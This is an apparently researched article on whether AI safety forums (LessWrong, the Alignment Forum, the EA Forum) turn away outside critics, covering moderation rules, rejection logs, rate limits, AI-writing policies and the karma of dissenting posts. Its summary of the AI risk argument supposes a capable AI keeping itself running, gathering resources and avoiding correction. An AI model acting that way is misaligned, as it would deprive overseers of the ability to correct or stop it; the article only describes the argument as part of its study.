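# Do AI safety forums filter out outside critics of AI risk arguments?

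## The three forums, their critics and the ways a critic can be lost

Much of the public argument about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe takes place on three linked discussion websites: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Some of the field's research appears there before it reaches a journal, or instead of reaching one. Critics of the argument, many of them academics, complain that moderators turn them away, that users vote them down, or that the arguing wears them out. Defenders reply that strong dissent does well on the forums and that moderators refuse only weak posts. Both sides could be describing real events, because critics can drop out at several points and for different reasons.

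### Who runs the forums and who reads them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for people who had liked the Sequences, his roughly 700 blog posts on how to reason well. In LessWrong's *New User's Guide* (2023), the site's lead moderator says that the site is about rationality but that the team behind it is motivated mainly by wanting powerful AI to turn out well. That team is part of Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which also runs the Alignment Forum and wrote much of the EA Forum's code.

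The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Anyone can read it, but only members can post directly. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a question-and-answer page from 2021, put the membership at 50 to 100 people, drawn from companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, research groups such as Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the funder Open Philanthropy. Members can also promote other people's posts from LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, the two sites share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. A non-member can submit a text for review, and it goes up on LessWrong whatever the reviewers decide.

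To join the Alignment Forum, a person needs several existing members to be excited by their work; working on alignment for a living is not enough. In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, one of the people who set up the forum said membership was restricted because almost every researcher they consulted had refused to take part in an open forum, expecting the quality to be low.

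The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and that funds much AI safety work. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the site. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng (2026) announced that Toby Tremlett had taken over the site and its moderators from her, and estimated the team's effort in 2026 at a little over one and a half full-time jobs. Cheng mentioned in a forum comment that the Centre also houses EA Funds, a grantmaker.

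Money and staff connect the forums to the institutions that shape AI safety. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $2.59 million to Lightcone Infrastructure for LessWrong and exploratory projects (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, 2023). Lightcone has since come to depend on private donors, but Coefficient Giving's staff still use the forums. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 EA Forum post, advertises for grantmakers to work with Coefficient Giving. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving mainly funds, describes LessWrong as a de facto gathering place for alignment researchers.

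In 2023 Open Philanthropy also tried to measure the influence by asking about 350 people what had helped them into their work or made them better at it. Roughly 45 listed Yudkowsky's writing among their top four influences, 40 listed the rest of LessWrong, and 125 listed the careers charity 80,000 Hours, according to a fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who worked on these surveys, warned that they measure harm poorly because the funder invited people whose work it already thought promising, and such people are more likely than most to have benefited from the forums. An academic whom LessWrong had put off the subject would not have received the questionnaire.

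### The AI risk argument and those who dispute it

The AI risk argument runs roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI systems that plan and act better than people do at most tasks. Nobody can reliably give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend, because training rewards behaviour that looks right, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather resources, keep itself running and avoid correction, since these help with almost any goal. If it also outmatched people, they might be unable to stop it, which could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. *Contesting AI Safety*, a critique published by Tech Policy Press, traces the worry back to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

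Machine learning researchers tend to raise technical objections. They doubt that AI systems will behave as single-minded agents, or they expect engineers to notice and fix faults along the way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a version of the second point as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Other critics dispute the forecasts, especially the short timelines. The political objection is that talk of extinction distracts from what AI companies are doing now. AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour conditions and concentrated power, raise a similar objection on ethical grounds. Their field has its own conferences, notably FAccT and AIES, so they have somewhere else to publish.

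*Why They Disagree* (2025) examined 7,477 pairs drawn from debates about existential risk and found that the two sides diverged disproportionately over forecasts and causal claims. Forecasts made up about 25% of the points of divergence but only 11% of premises overall, and causal claims made up 40% of the points of divergence but 29% of premises. Value judgements stayed at about their usual share, 16%. If the same holds on the forums, most critics there dispute matters on which the regulars have written at length and consider themselves well informed, so a regular can easily take disagreement for ignorance.

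An **outside critic** disputes the AI risk argument and made their name outside these forums. An **inside dissenter** is an established forum member who disputes all or part of the argument. Inside dissenters know the vocabulary, have karma and have friends among the readers. If their dissent scores highly, that is good evidence that the forum tolerates the view, but rather weak evidence of how it would receive the same view from a stranger. Disagreement over details is weaker evidence still. For example, the head of Lightcone thinks the timelines in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario whose website his team built, are too short, but he still regards the danger as real.

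### Where a critic can drop out

Readers vote a post up if they want to see more posts like it and down if they want to see fewer. The total, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays the post. Users with more karma cast heavier votes. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so a reader can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Whether readers use the two votes as intended is an empirical question.

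With that in place, the ways of losing a critic look like this:

| Stage | Who acts | What the forum's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Never arriving | Neither moderators nor users; the critic stays away | Nothing |
| Refusal of a first post or comment | Moderators | On LessWrong, the refused text without its author's name |
| Downvoting | Other users | A low score |
| Rate limit (a cap on how often someone may post) | Moderators write the rule; users' votes can trigger it | The low score behind it |
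| Leaving | The critic, perhaps in reaction to the others | A last post, seldom with a reason |
| Being tolerated but ignored | Other users, by not replying | A post with little discussion under it |

The first and fifth rows are cases of self-selection, in which people stay away or leave without any moderator acting. Their choice can still be a response to how others behave. If the members who disagree most leave first, those who remain are more alike, which makes the forum less inviting to the next dissenter. This process is called evaporative cooling.

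Voting can also filter out posts that moderators would otherwise block, and vice versa. In LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the team described its choice in 2023 as one between approving poor first submissions, so that users could vote them down, and blocking them before anyone saw them. It moved towards blocking and published the rejected texts so that outsiders could check its decisions. A newcomer whose post was rejected under the new practice might well have been voted down to minus ten under the old one. A rise in rejections therefore does not by itself mean that a forum is losing more critics, and a forum with few rejections may be relying on votes to filter posts.

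Many critics never get as far as either. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh as distinguishing four ways in which AI ethics and AI safety researchers deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and critical bridging. Researchers who disengage or coexist have little reason to open an account on LessWrong. According to Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thinks unsubstantiated claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to conclude that its users are overconfident amateurs. Those academics are rejecting the forum by their own standard of quality.

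Other critics stay away because they have found more receptive communities elsewhere. *Abstracted Away* (2026) was written by critical scholars who felt alienated in computational AI research and looked for spaces that would take their concerns seriously. They found one among technology scholars around Stanford's education school. Their complaint was about AI research in general, so it isn't evidence of bad treatment on the forums, but their experience shows how a critic can settle elsewhere without any forum moderator being involved.

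### Viewpoint filters and quality filters

A **viewpoint filter** removes content because of the position it takes, while a **quality filter** removes content for poor reasoning or lack of novelty, whatever its position. LessWrong's policy, as written, is a quality filter. The *New User's Guide* asks newcomers to address existing arguments on their topic and allows them to question positions common on the site if they do so. The message that LessWrong shows to first-time posters compares a first post to a university application. Journals ask something similar of their authors, and a forum that let each newcomer reopen the same debate would soon lose its experienced readers.

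A rule can be worded neutrally, however, and still require more work from one side. Suppose two newcomers each write a short essay about AI. The first accepts that a capable system would resist correction and proposes a way to detect this. The second denies that it would resist. Under the rule on existing arguments, the first essay builds on earlier discussion almost automatically, because most of the site already accepts its premise. The second newcomer has to find and answer earlier defences of that premise, which may be scattered across a decade of posts and comments. The *New User's Guide* adds to this difference by saying that many topics have an answer "strongly implied by core content on the site", and that the Sequences are highly relevant to AI. Moderators may also refuse posts for reasoning mistakes that the Sequences cover. The writer of the Sequences is also among the best-known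 proponents of the AI risk argument.

An inside dissenter learned the background years ago, but an outside critic is expected to learn it before posting for the first time. The *New User's Guide* warns that the bar for newcomers writing about AI is particularly high. The moderator who posted the first-post message for comment was unsure how to treat people unfamiliar with the background, since a rule requiring it easily becomes burdensome, but newcomers without context are a real nuisance.

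Refusal rates alone cannot show whether moderators filter posts by viewpoint or by quality. For example, if moderators refuse posts from 40 of 80 newcomers who accept the AI risk argument and from 15 of 20 who dispute it, the refusal rates are 50% and 75%. Prejudice against the critics' view would produce that gap, but so would an even-handed quality filter if critics more often repeated points that had been answered years earlier. Telling the two apart requires comparing posts of equal quality, which a pure quality filter should refuse at the same rate whichever side they take.

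Quality is hard to grade. If graders count familiarity with earlier forum debates as part of quality, as LessWrong does, outsiders who lack it get lower grades, and the filter looks fair despite the extra burden on them. If graders ignore familiarity, moderators who reject a stale argument look biased. A careful study would grade both ways and report both results. LessWrong's public log of rejected texts makes this possible in principle, using graders from both camps who don't know what the moderators decided. The EA Forum had no such log in July 2026, though Cheng wanted to add one. An experiment would give clearer evidence by submitting matched essays that differ only in their conclusion, or the same essay under a known and an unknown name. The second version would detect a preference for insiders rather than hostility to a view.

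Individual complaints seldom settle whether a forum filters out critics. *Issue with AI alignment* (2023), an EA Forum post, describes how its writer had trouble publishing an idea on LessWrong, lost the account in the process and concluded that the field suffers from gatekeeping. A writer would feel this way whether the moderator was enforcing a viewpoint or refusing a muddled draft.

Even a perfect study of submissions would miss the people who never submitted. If a thousand researchers doubt the AI risk argument and only ten post on LessWrong, all ten could get a fair hearing and the moderation record would still contain nothing about the other 990. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, feared that the most scrupulous newcomers, perhaps also the likeliest to write well, would take the warning in the site's first-post message too seriously and delay posting. After a week he reported no obvious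 fall in the number of people submitting. But the total could hold steady while the mix of people changed, and there is no record of who read the warning and left, or what they thought.

Evidence about these critics has to come from outside the forums. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, which is consistent with critics never coming near the forums. But co-authorship records cover only published papers, and much of the forum debate never becomes a paper. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, has the same limit and acknowledges that it may have missed what happens on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

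## Moderation rules and records: what gets refused and why

Critics who do submit something leave a record, at least on LessWrong. Suppose a computer science professor writes a first post explaining why they doubt that a capable AI system would resist correction. A moderator will read it before any other user does.

### A professor's first post

LessWrong's staff review the first post or comment from every new account before it appears. The notice newcomers see while writing advises them to put their main point, and the strongest argument for it, in the opening paragraphs. Newcomers can initially make only three comments a day and one post a week, and these limits loosen as they gain karma. In *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*, a draft, the moderators explained that a post's strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another.

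When moderators reject a submission, they select one or more standard reasons, and the author receives a short explanation of each. *[New] Rejected Content Section* listed these reasons in 2023. Under "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", moderators wrote that they look for good reasoning, a new point, new evidence or progress on earlier discussion. Ruby, a moderator, took "101-level" to mean questions and comments that nobody would make after reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk, and learning a few standard ideas. One of those ideas is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. When a commenter urged Ruby to distinguish people who ask basic questions from people who knowingly criticise the basics, Ruby strongly agreed.

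The reason "Not addressing relevant prior discussion" covers posts that ignore arguments much of the audience already knows. Its explanation also lists attacking a position without making clear who holds it, for instance by including no links, which critics are especially likely to do. Moderators can also refuse a post as muddled if it fails to respond to basic arguments on its topic, so the professor's post could be refused on both grounds for the same omission. The remaining reasons include missing "rationality basics" (such as expressing uncertainty in numbers), an unclear introduction, a blog post copied from elsewhere and written for a different audience, and gratuitous offence.

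Academic habits can also count against a submission. A later version of the AI template recommends a short text built around the writer's strongest argument rather than a long, comprehensive essay, and acknowledges that academic norms differ. A professor who adapts a journal article for the site is therefore likely to submit the kind of text that moderators least want from a newcomer.

None of the standard reasons for refusal mentions a writer's conclusion, but some of the looser wording from 2023 comes close. In the discussion under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator drafted answers for people whose posts the team had refused. One reason in the draft was a mix of bad arguments and "obviously bad positions". Ruby's quality scale, which ran from spam at Level 0 to the work of top researchers at Level 7, defined Level 3 as contributions that "don't seem that wrong or confused".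 How wrong a post seems depends partly on what the moderator already believes. A moderator who thinks AI could kill everyone will probably find a confident denial more wrong than an equally careless warning, even if they have no ill will towards critics.

The same draft responds to the charge that the site is an echo chamber. It says that the team tries hard not to reject posts merely because it disagrees with them, and that critics do best when they argue against the reasons for a common view as well as the view itself.

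Another draft in that discussion deals with people who call AI risk a dumb concern. The moderator conceded that this is a fairly reasonable reaction from someone who has only just heard the claim, but said the site had received so many such posts that another added nothing. The moderator would welcome someone who disproved or found a way around individual claims in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's catalogue of reasons to expect catastrophe. Newcomers whose first attempt at writing about AI fell short were advised to spend about 16 hours reading and 4 hours thinking before they tried again, and the moderator was content to lose people with confused views who would not do so. Those 20 hours are a modest commitment for a student who hopes to join the field, but a professor who wants to raise one objection would be giving up half a working week with no promise of publication.

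### Why the bar rose in 2023

Before 2023, LessWrong's moderators approved most posts that were earnest and readable, though they often downvoted the weak ones. After AI became front-page news, the site's traffic doubled in a year, and after Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* magazine, some newcomers came to accuse the regulars of belonging to a doomsday cult. When the team announced tighter rules, it said that many new users seemed to have come to discuss AI and had no particular commitment to the site's standards of argument.

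Ruby described moderation as a classification problem. A moderator of a given skill will make mistakes, and can only choose whether to make more of them by admitting weak posts or by refusing good ones. A low bar makes sense when few people are joining, because a weak post then does little harm, but when many are joining it lets in enough weak posts to drive good writers away. Ruby estimated that the team had been admitting anything at Level 2 (reasonably well written or at least earnest) or above, and proposed a bar between Levels 2.5 and 4.

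The team saw that this could make it miss some criticism. It listed what to do about low-quality criticism as an open question, and acknowledged that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and a danger of groupthink. But it complained that much of the criticism it received was poorly thought out or went over old ground.

About two weeks after moderators began checking every newcomer's comment, one of them reported that they were refusing around nine comments and a few posts a day. Two or three comments a day from fairly new users met the bar, so roughly one comment in five got through. The moderators do not appear to have published a newer count. In 2026 one of them wrote of a "daily deluge" of new users whose posts relied on AI-written text, but gave no number.

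### The public log of refusals

LessWrong's log of refused texts usually gives the reason for each refusal. Writers who disagree with a refusal can message the team, complain in the monthly open thread or write a post about the site's moderation.

We found no published audit that sorts the log's refused texts by the side they take on AI risk, only a few impressions and examples. One reader who scrolled through the log when it opened in 2023 found an article in Chinese, a video message addressed to Yudkowsky and a submission from a writer who heard voices at night, along with a good deal of amateur fiction and many basic questions. The newcomer who wrote *A Letter to the Editor* read refusals to learn the site's rules, and was surprised by how many posts the moderators had rejected because they knew or suspected that an AI had written them.

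Some of the refused writers share the moderators' worry about AI. One had argued that capitalism would lead companies to build human-level AI and that this would cause human extinction. A regular replied that this was a fairly mainstream position on LessWrong, and guessed that the posts had failed because they suggested nothing practical. The moderators' 2023 notes on common failures include naive plans for making AI safe and posts arguing that alignment is doomed, a conclusion the moderator did not strongly dispute. Other refused posts take no side. *Is Intelligence a Process Rather Than an Entity?* speculates that intelligence is a flow rather than a possession, and the moderators refused it because it fell short of the bar for new users and contained AI-written text.

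These examples show that moderators also refuse people who agree with them, but not whether critics are refused more often. A researcher could check this by comparing the share of critics among refused first posts with their share among accepted ones, since both sets are public. As with refusal rates, a gap could still reflect differences in the quality of the posts.

The appeals procedure has a gap for newcomers, because a complaint written as a post goes through the same review as the refused post. *A Constructive Newcomer's Reflection on LessWrong's AI* was written by someone whose first post, on the inner workings of a type of neural network, had been refused mainly because its style resembled AI writing. The moderators refused the complaint under the same rule. It can still be read in the log, but few regulars will see it there.

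### What a strict bar costs

The table below uses the 2023 figures of nine refused and 2.5 admitted comments a day to estimate roughly how much good criticism a strict moderation standard might exclude. Nobody knows how many of the nine refused comments were good critiques of the AI risk argument, so the shares in the first column are assumptions.

| Assumed share of good critiques among refused comments | Good critiques refused per day | Good critiques refused per year | Other refused comments for each good critique |
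|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 33 | 99 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 164 | 19 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 657 | 4 |

If 5% of refused comments were good critiques, abolishing the review would let in 164 of them a year along with about 3,100 other comments, when the site was admitting only about 900 comments a year from newcomers. Few moderators would accept that. If the share were 20%, the case for a strict bar would look much weaker.

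Even in the middle row, where only 5% of refusals are good critiques, moderators could be refusing most of the good critiques that newcomers submit. Suppose one in ten admitted comments is a good critique, which makes 0.25 a day. Newcomers would then be submitting 0.70 good critiques a day, and moderators would be refusing 0.45 of them, or 64%. The share is that large because moderators refuse almost four comments for every one they admit.

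Rereading the refused comments that argue against AI risk would take moderators less time than lowering the bar for everyone. If these were 15% of refusals, moderators would have to reread only one or two a day, and under the 5% assumption a third of those would be good. An outside audit would not take long either. A sample of 200 refused comments, about three weeks' worth at the 2023 rate, should contain around 2, 10 or 40 good critiques, depending on which row of the table is most accurate. The estimate rests on two busy weeks in 2023, leaves out posts, and relies on the moderators' judgment of which comments met the bar.

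### Rate limits after admission

If the moderators approve the professor's post, other users vote on it, and bad scores can lead to a rate limit. LessWrong introduced these limits as a milder alternative to bans. Some apply automatically to users whose recent posts and comments have scored badly, while moderators impose others by hand. A strict limit might allow one comment every three days. In 2023, after complaints, the team changed the rules to let rate-limited users reply freely under their own posts, so a critic can at least defend an argument there.

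In early 2024 the team tried a rule that flagged users for review if they had received several downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma on comments whose total score was already negative. The moderator who explained the rule put the threshold at five downvotes. Moderators reviewed each flagged user and limited about 60% of them. The same moderator did not think the rule had "an amazing track record" so far, and acknowledged that users limited by hand probably saw no explanation when they tried to comment.

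The rule does not mention opinions, but it gives the deciding votes to people with high karma. Most of them earned it by writing things that other regulars like, and most regulars accept much of the AI risk argument. If they downvote comments because they disagree, those votes help get the commenters flagged for moderators. The manual review is meant to catch such cases, and the fact that 40% of flagged users received no limit suggests that it has some effect.

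The automatic limits also disadvantage people who write infrequently. According to users, the limits are based on a person's last 20 posts and comments, so a badly received comment counts for about three weeks if its author comments daily, but for ten months if they comment twice a month. Outside critics are much more likely than regular users to comment that rarely.

Moderators sometimes reverse a limit. In 2023, after a public complaint, a moderator reread a limited newcomer's posts, was no longer sure the limit had been right, and lifted it. The warning the newcomer received had been mostly a template. The case suggests that the team is willing to correct itself, but it raises doubts about how closely the team read the posts the first time.

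### Leniency towards critics, and two complaints

A LessWrong moderator has said they try hard to moderate criticism of AI risk more leniently, and they think most of the team does too. They said they could not tell whether they were correcting too little or too much for their own bias, and asked readers to report examples. They were replying to a user who thought LessWrong held pessimists about AI to lower standards than optimists. The user agreed that the team tries hard to be fair, and does so more effectively than most teams would, but expected the site's culture to keep drifting towards pessimism.

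Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, similarly wrote in 2024 that he felt he applied a substantially higher standard before limiting or banning people who disagreed with him. He invited users to complain if moderators ever acted on opinions alone. He did feel free to judge how people reason, and thought LessWrong was probably not the place for those who argue from authority, dislike speaking in probabilities or resist breaking a question down into mechanisms.

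These accounts of what moderators intend sound sincere, but nobody has measured whether they succeed. Habryka's exception also matters for academics. A professor who writes that most experts in a field reject a claim is offering ordinary academic evidence, but a moderator could read it as an argument from authority. Someone who considers it meaningless to put a probability on human extinction disagrees with LessWrong about method as well as about AI, and the leniency towards disagreement about AI does not extend to disagreement about method.

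In the earlier EA Forum post, the writer blamed gatekeeping for their troubles on LessWrong. They had added detail to a first draft after hearing that it was too simple, then simplified it after hearing that it was too complex. Eventually a moderator said that they had a policy of not reading the text in enough detail to decide, and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The writer tried the open thread instead and lost the account. The refused text proposed a way of measuring whether AI is aligned and did not dispute the AI risk argument. An EA Forum reader found its thoughts scattered and hard to follow. The process understandably felt arbitrary, but it is evidence of overworked moderators and thin feedback, which would affect critics along with everyone else.

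A second complaint came from a user who did dispute AI doom. In April 2024, after LessWrong had limited a group of accounts for about three weeks each, this user protested that the moderators had given no warning and no examples of bad comments. The user expected to find that the moderators had targeted people for their views on AI, and checked roughly fifteen limited accounts. At least four belonged to people the user classed as believing in AI doom. The user traced only one limit to a single, heavily downvoted comment about AI, and concluded that views on AI did not explain the pattern.

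A critic with a grievance had reason to find bias, so that conclusion carries some weight. But the sample is small, and one person sorted it, skipping several accounts with negative karma because the reason for limiting them seemed obvious. It also lacks a comparison group. If nine in ten active users believed in AI doom, four out of fifteen would suggest that unbelievers were much more likely to be limited.

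Habryka replied that moderators had talked to the user three times in the preceding months. In one message he quoted, they described the rate limit itself as the warning. In another, they cited voting patterns as a sign that people were not finding the user's comments helpful. He stood by all the limits in the group, but conceded that the team had not given established users enough chance to argue back. He added that new users are mostly not owed an explanation. The complainant pointed out that the team had sent others the same message word for word, and called the site a private fiefdom.

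In the best-known recent ban, LessWrong's moderators banned the long-standing commenter Said Achmiz in August 2025. They objected to his style of commenting, which they thought wore down other writers, rather than to his position on AI, so the ban does not help show whether the forum filters out critics of AI risk arguments. The dispute has continued, and LessWrong's *LW Moderation* page lists a lengthy response to the ban from May 2026.

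### Admission to the Alignment Forum

The professor's way onto the Alignment Forum is to have a LessWrong post promoted. If a post hasn't been promoted after a day, its writer can ask the team for a decision. In the discussion about transparent membership, one of the forum's operators said they got only one or two such requests a month and could have handled ten times as many.

Membership is much harder to get. The same operator wrote that the team almost never invites anyone without a long record of alignment contributions "that we think are good". The team does not reply to applications, and it rejected trial memberships because people resent losing something they have had. The researcher who had started the discussion had published safety papers at AI conferences, and asked whether this record was good enough. The operator answered that the team had considered the question and decided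 it was not, but admitted a possible blind spot about the researcher's field, the study of how AI models work internally. The researcher thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into a conference than a post onto the Alignment Forum.

If a researcher who accepted the forum's aims struggled with this standard, an outside critic has little chance of meeting it, because someone who doubts that alignment is an urgent problem will seldom have spent years working on it. The rule does not explicitly exclude critics, and a specialist forum may reasonably prefer contributors with that experience.

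### Rules on AI-written text

Since 2025, refusals have increasingly concerned how people write rather than what they argue. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from submitting any text produced by a language model. Established users may use AI as an assistant if they spend at least a minute on every 50 words, vouch for the content and avoid typical chatbot style.

In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the LessWrong team admitted in 2026 that its earlier policy on AI-written text had amounted to a ban, which it had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. The new rules require writers to put AI-written or heavily AI-edited text in labelled blocks. Research help and light editing need no label. Software now rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, including those by established users,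 whom the team had previously spared. Little has changed for newcomers, since the team still expects to refuse most first posts that are mostly labelled AI text.

An established reputation helps a writer even under the stricter rules. Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher on the inner workings of AI models, dictates many of his posts, has an AI turn the recordings into prose and then edits the results. He worried that several of his popular posts would need labels. The moderators found that the detector had scored them at zero and told him they were fine. A professor who used the same method for a first post might also pass the detector, but would have no reputation on the forum to help if the detector flagged the post.

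These rules don't depend on a writer's view of AI risk, but they make the log harder to interpret. When moderators refuse a critic's post for its AI-written prose, the refusal doesn't show how they would have judged the argument. The rules may also disadvantage non-native English speakers who rely on AI to write well, whichever side they take.

### The EA Forum's lower bar

The EA Forum has traditionally checked newcomers for spam and left users to judge quality by voting. *Forum update* (2020) explained that posts by new users would stay hidden until a moderator had reviewed the user, to keep out spam. Cheng's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* still described the volunteers' job as approving accounts that were not spam and helping users who seemed confused. The professor's post would almost certainly appear there, even in a version that LessWrong had refused. The public warnings and bans on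 the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* page are for conduct such as incivility, trolling and returning under a new name after a ban.

The EA Forum's rules on AI-written text are also looser than LessWrong's. Since July 2026 it has run posts through a detector and labelled them, from "Partly AI-written" to almost entirely AI-written, instead of refusing them. A professor who drafted in another language and had an AI translate the draft could publish the translation on the EA Forum with a label, but not as a first post on LessWrong.

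The gap has narrowed since June 2025, when Cheng announced that moderators could move weak posts by new users off the front page and into a less visible section. Cheng also described LessWrong as much more opinionated about what it allows. One user, Jason, pointed out that people often post criticism from new, anonymous accounts, and asked moderators to err on the side of leaving such posts on the front page. Cheng replied that moderators had moved very few posts and that anyone could check which ones.

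Later in 2025 the EA Forum also adopted LessWrong's automatic rate limits, partly in response to low-quality AI-written posts. Jason feared that a committed minority could use strong downvotes to nearly ban people with unpopular views, and suggested limiting users only when about two thirds of the votes on their work were negative. He also wanted a moderator to review any limit on request. Cheng promised to consider this once there was more data on how the limits worked.

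## How dissenting posts are voted on

Once a post is up, its visibility depends largely on other users' votes. Both forums keep a public list of posts that members have tagged as sceptical of AI risk, with each post's karma and number of comments. The EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* page had about 185 entries in July 2026, and LessWrong's *AI Risk Skepticism* page had a little over 30 early that year. The lists miss dissenting posts that nobody tagged and include some posts that only discuss scepticism or argue against it.

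### Twelve dissenting posts

The table below draws on these lists and adds one famous older post. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), one of the entries, answers a podcast interview with Yudkowsky almost claim by claim. Pope calls himself an "alignment insider" and puts the chance of doom at around 5%. One of his main objections is to Yudkowsky's comparison of AI training to evolution. Pope argues that evolution could shape only how human brains learn, while training adjusts an AI's values and thinking directly. He concludes that evolution's failure to give people the goals it selected for is weak evidence about AI.

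Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar objection to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They add that the book makes no testable predictions about present systems, and they compare its method to theology. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. They published the essay on the company's website in November 2025, and Vasco Grilo, an EA Forum regular, crossposted it in January 2026.

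| Post | Author | Standing | Forum | Year posted | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts on the Singularity Institute | Holden Karnofsky | Outside critic | LessWrong | 2012 | – | – |
| Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case | Katja Grace | Inside dissenter | LessWrong | 2022 | 375 | 125 |
| AGI Isn't Close | Toni Muendel | Outside critic | EA Forum | 2022 | −8 | 24 |
| My highly personal skepticism braindump | Nuño Sempere | Inside dissenter | EA Forum | 2023 | 442 | 116 |
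| My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die" | Quintin Pope | Inside dissenter | LessWrong | 2023 | 363 | 233 |
| Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom | Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | Inside dissenters | LessWrong | 2024 | 111 | 200 |
| Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong | Alex Turner | Inside dissenter | LessWrong | 2024 | 173 | 96 |
| The Dissolution of AI Safety | Roko | Inside dissenter | EA Forum | 2024 | −7 | 0 |
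| Why misaligned AGI won't lead to mass killings | Julian Nalenz | Outside critic | EA Forum | 2025 | −3 | 5 |
| The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers | Ben Landau-Taylor (link posted by a member) | Outside critic | EA Forum | 2025 | 12 | 2 |
| Unfalsifiable stories of doom | Barnett and colleagues (crossposted by a member) | Inside dissenters | EA Forum | 2026 | 108 | 91 |
| AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports | Oscar Davies | Outside critic | EA Forum | 2026 | −2 | 0 |

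Karnofsky has no score because neither list includes his post. He was then known for running GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and he argued against donating to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was not a typical outsider, although people often cite the post as proof that LessWrong welcomes outsiders. His work already interested many of the site's readers, and he went on to help found Open Philanthropy.

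The scores also change over time. In an earlier copy of LessWrong's list, titled *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism*, Jacob Cannell's "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" had 109 points and 111 comments. By early 2026 its score had fallen to 91, but it still had 111 comments, so no new comments explained the drop. Pope's objections gained six points over the same period.

### Who gets upvoted

Inside dissenters wrote all six posts in the table that scored above 100, and no outside critic with a recorded score got more than 12. The table exaggerates this gap because its twelve posts include several of the best-known successes and four of the five posts about AI with negative scores on the EA Forum's list. On the full list of tagged dissenting posts, negative scores are rare and about a fifth of the posts have fewer than ten points, so a lukewarm reception is much more likely than a hostile one.

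Being well known on the forum doesn't guarantee a good score. Roko has been a familiar name on LessWrong since its early years, but his post still fell to −7 and got no comments. The three downvoted outsiders were little-known writers, so their scores are poor evidence of how the forum would receive an established academic.

The popular dissenters also tend to dispute less of the argument. Pope's 5% estimate is much lower than Yudkowsky's, but most people would still find a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe alarming. Sempere objected to estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes and to the social pressure behind them, particularly among people who had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that they agreed with much of the post and suspected that their own 5% already allowed for such worries. Muendel, by contrast, denied that human-level AI was close.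 It is hard to know whether readers responded to the size of the disagreement, the quality of the argument or the writer's name, because the three usually go together.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous EA Forum regular, published a critique of the timeline models in the *AI 2027* scenario, and it scored 286. A year later Davies published two critiques of the same scenario, which scored 0 and −2. But titotal's post takes about 40 minutes to read and Davies's take two or three minutes each, so the difference in scores is weak evidence of favouritism.

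A critic's reception can improve over several years, as James Fodor's did on the EA Forum. The five parts of his 2018 critique of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* scored between 3 and 22. His 2020 critique of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, scored 111, and a 2025 post doubting that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 scored 134. Part of the rise probably came from the forum's growth, and not all his later posts did so well. Still, a critic judging the forum only by its response in 2018 might have concluded that nobody there was interested.

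Several well-known academic sceptics appear on the EA Forum's list only because members posted their work or interviews with them. The scores are 63 for an interview with the neuroscientist Blake Richards, 45 for a paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, 24 for an article by Oren Etzioni, 23 for remarks by Yann LeCun and 14 for the roboticist Rodney Brooks. None of these posts scored below zero, so readers don't vote posts down just for being sceptical. But the posts drew between 0 and 14 comments each, and the critics were seldom there to reply. Trazzi, who interviewed Richards, felt no pushback on the EA Forum for suggesting that sceptics might be right, though he explained that he had only meant to encourage dialogue between the two camps.

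Newcomers can also get a friendly response. Zed Tarar's critical review of AI risk, published on the EA Forum in 2023, scored a modest 30, but two regulars urged him to stay, and one praised him for challenging the forum's orthodoxy.

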